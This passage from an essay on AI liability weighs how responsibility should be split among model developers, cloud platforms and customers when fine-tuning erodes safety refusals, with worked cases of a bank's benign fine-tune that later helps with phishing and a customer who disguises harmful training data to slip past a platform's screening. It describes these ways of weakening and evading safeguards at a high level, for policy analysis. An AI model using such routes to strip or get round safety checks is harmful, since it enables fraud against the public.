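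One approach bases liability on causation. If the base model doesn't produce the harmful output in a statistically significant share of tests, the customer alone is liable. If it does, the developer is liable, and if both the base model and the modification contribute, the two can be jointly liable. The result depends on the number of tests. A base model that gives the harmful answer 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of never giving it in 100 trials, and would then appear not to be the cause.

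A bigger problem is that this rule counts only the untouched model's behaviour as the developer's contribution. Seth and colleagues' experiments showed that the same data can badly weaken one model's refusals and barely affect another's. When a model loses most of its refusals, both the customer's data and the model's own fragility are causes. Hacker and Holweg can partly answer this objection, because they would still hold a developer liable in some cases for failing to warn of known limitations. A court could go further and examine how well comparable models keep their refusals after the same training.

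Dividing duties can also leave some of them undone. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) found this weakness in copyright policy, where official documents assign duties along the chain without consistently specifying what happens if nobody performs them. A company may also rely on somebody else's duty. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how with a mathematical model. A developer brings a product to safety level b₀, and a fine-tuner raises it to b₁. They share revenue of r · b₁, with a fraction δ going to the developer. In the simplest version, their profits are

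developer: δ · r · b₁ − c₀ · b₀²

fine-tuner: (1 − δ) · r · b₁ − c₁ · (b₁ − b₀)²,

where c₀ and c₁ set the cost of adding safety. Let r be 4, both costs 1 and the shares equal. Without regulation, each company adds one unit of safety, the product reaches 2 and the developer earns 3. Now suppose a regulator requires the fine-tuner, but not the developer, to deliver at least 1.6. The developer can add nothing, leave the fine-tuner to reach 1.6 alone, and earn 3.2. The rule has made the product less safe. Requiring the developer to reach 1 as well restores the level of 2.

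Their simple model leaves out the erosion of safeguards because it assumes that fine-tuning never reduces safety. But it shows why a weak duty on customers alone could lead developers to spend less on safeguards. The natural remedy is to put duties on both developers and customers and to say who pays if the evidence is missing. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary archive of original models, with a legal presumption against any developer that hadn't deposited one. The developer could rebut this by showing that its base model doesn't produce the harmful output. The scheme would need new legislation, but it would also solve a practical problem for customers whose base model the platform has retired.

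### A bank with harmless service logs

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a closed GPT model on Azure with 20,000 polite, harmless customer service conversations. The training file and the fine-tuned model pass Azure's checks, but the model now refuses far fewer requests for help with fraud, and a criminal uses it to write phishing messages.

There is a fair argument that the bank should have compared its fine-tuned model with the base model, but some proposals for dividing duties would not clearly have required it to. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* proposes that customers who modify a regulated model should have to register and show that the risk is acceptable if they knowingly altered its safeguards or had other reasons to believe the modification could be too risky. A bank that never tested its model might meet neither condition, so it could avoid these duties by not testing, unless the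 developer had explicitly warned it. Under Hacker and Holweg's two tracks, fine-tuning on harmless logs could easily count as a minor change that needs no test before release, though they expect negligence law to require some testing anyway. If the base model behaved well, their causation rule would then make the bank solely liable.

Under a better division of responsibility, the developer would publish its measurements of how fine-tuning erodes safeguards, and the platform would run the comparison and give the bank the result. A bank that deployed the model despite a bad result would have little excuse. If the platform had skipped the comparison or the developer had hidden what it knew, the bank could still compensate the victim first, but it should be able to recover part of the money from them.

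### A customer who deceives the platform

In another case, a customer disguises harmful training examples so that they pass the platform's screen, and then uses the model for crime. Under each of the four positions, the customer can bear the main blame. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* explains that malice differs from error because a malicious customer can prevent the harm simply by not causing it, while a designer has to defeat an intelligent opponent who can adapt.

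Holding the customer liable doesn't compensate the victim if the customer has disappeared or has no money. Under negligence law, a platform that took reasonable care would owe nothing. Disguised training data will sometimes fool a careful platform, as it often fooled Egler and colleagues' auditing agent. Porcaro's rule would make the platform pay anyway. This has some appeal as insurance, since the platform can spread the cost across its customers, but honest customers would then pay for crimes they couldn't prevent. A more modest duty to check customers' identities and keep records of their fine-tuning jobs would help investigators find the person responsible.

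### A model fine-tuned elsewhere and imported

Finally, suppose a company trains Llama on its own machines and imports the result into Bedrock. AWS has the weights and can see the traffic, but it never had the training file, so the argument that the platform sees everything doesn't hold. Meta has no control over the company's copy, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* accepts that many possible duties on developers are impractical for open models. It also notes that a customer who holds the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks. The argument for holding the customer responsible is therefore stronger here than in the bank's case.

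Meta still chose to release weights that anyone could modify. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold a frontier developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from derivative models for five years after such a release. This would give developers a reason to study the worst that fine-tuning could do before deciding whether to release the weights.

The importer may not have trained the model either. It could have downloaded a derivative from a third company that has no contract with AWS. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon", a term from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues for how little a company can see beyond its contractual partners. AWS could still test the model on arrival, whoever trained it, and compare it with the public version of Llama. A model trained from scratch would have no base model to compare it with, so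 AWS would first have to decide how often any model on its service should refuse.
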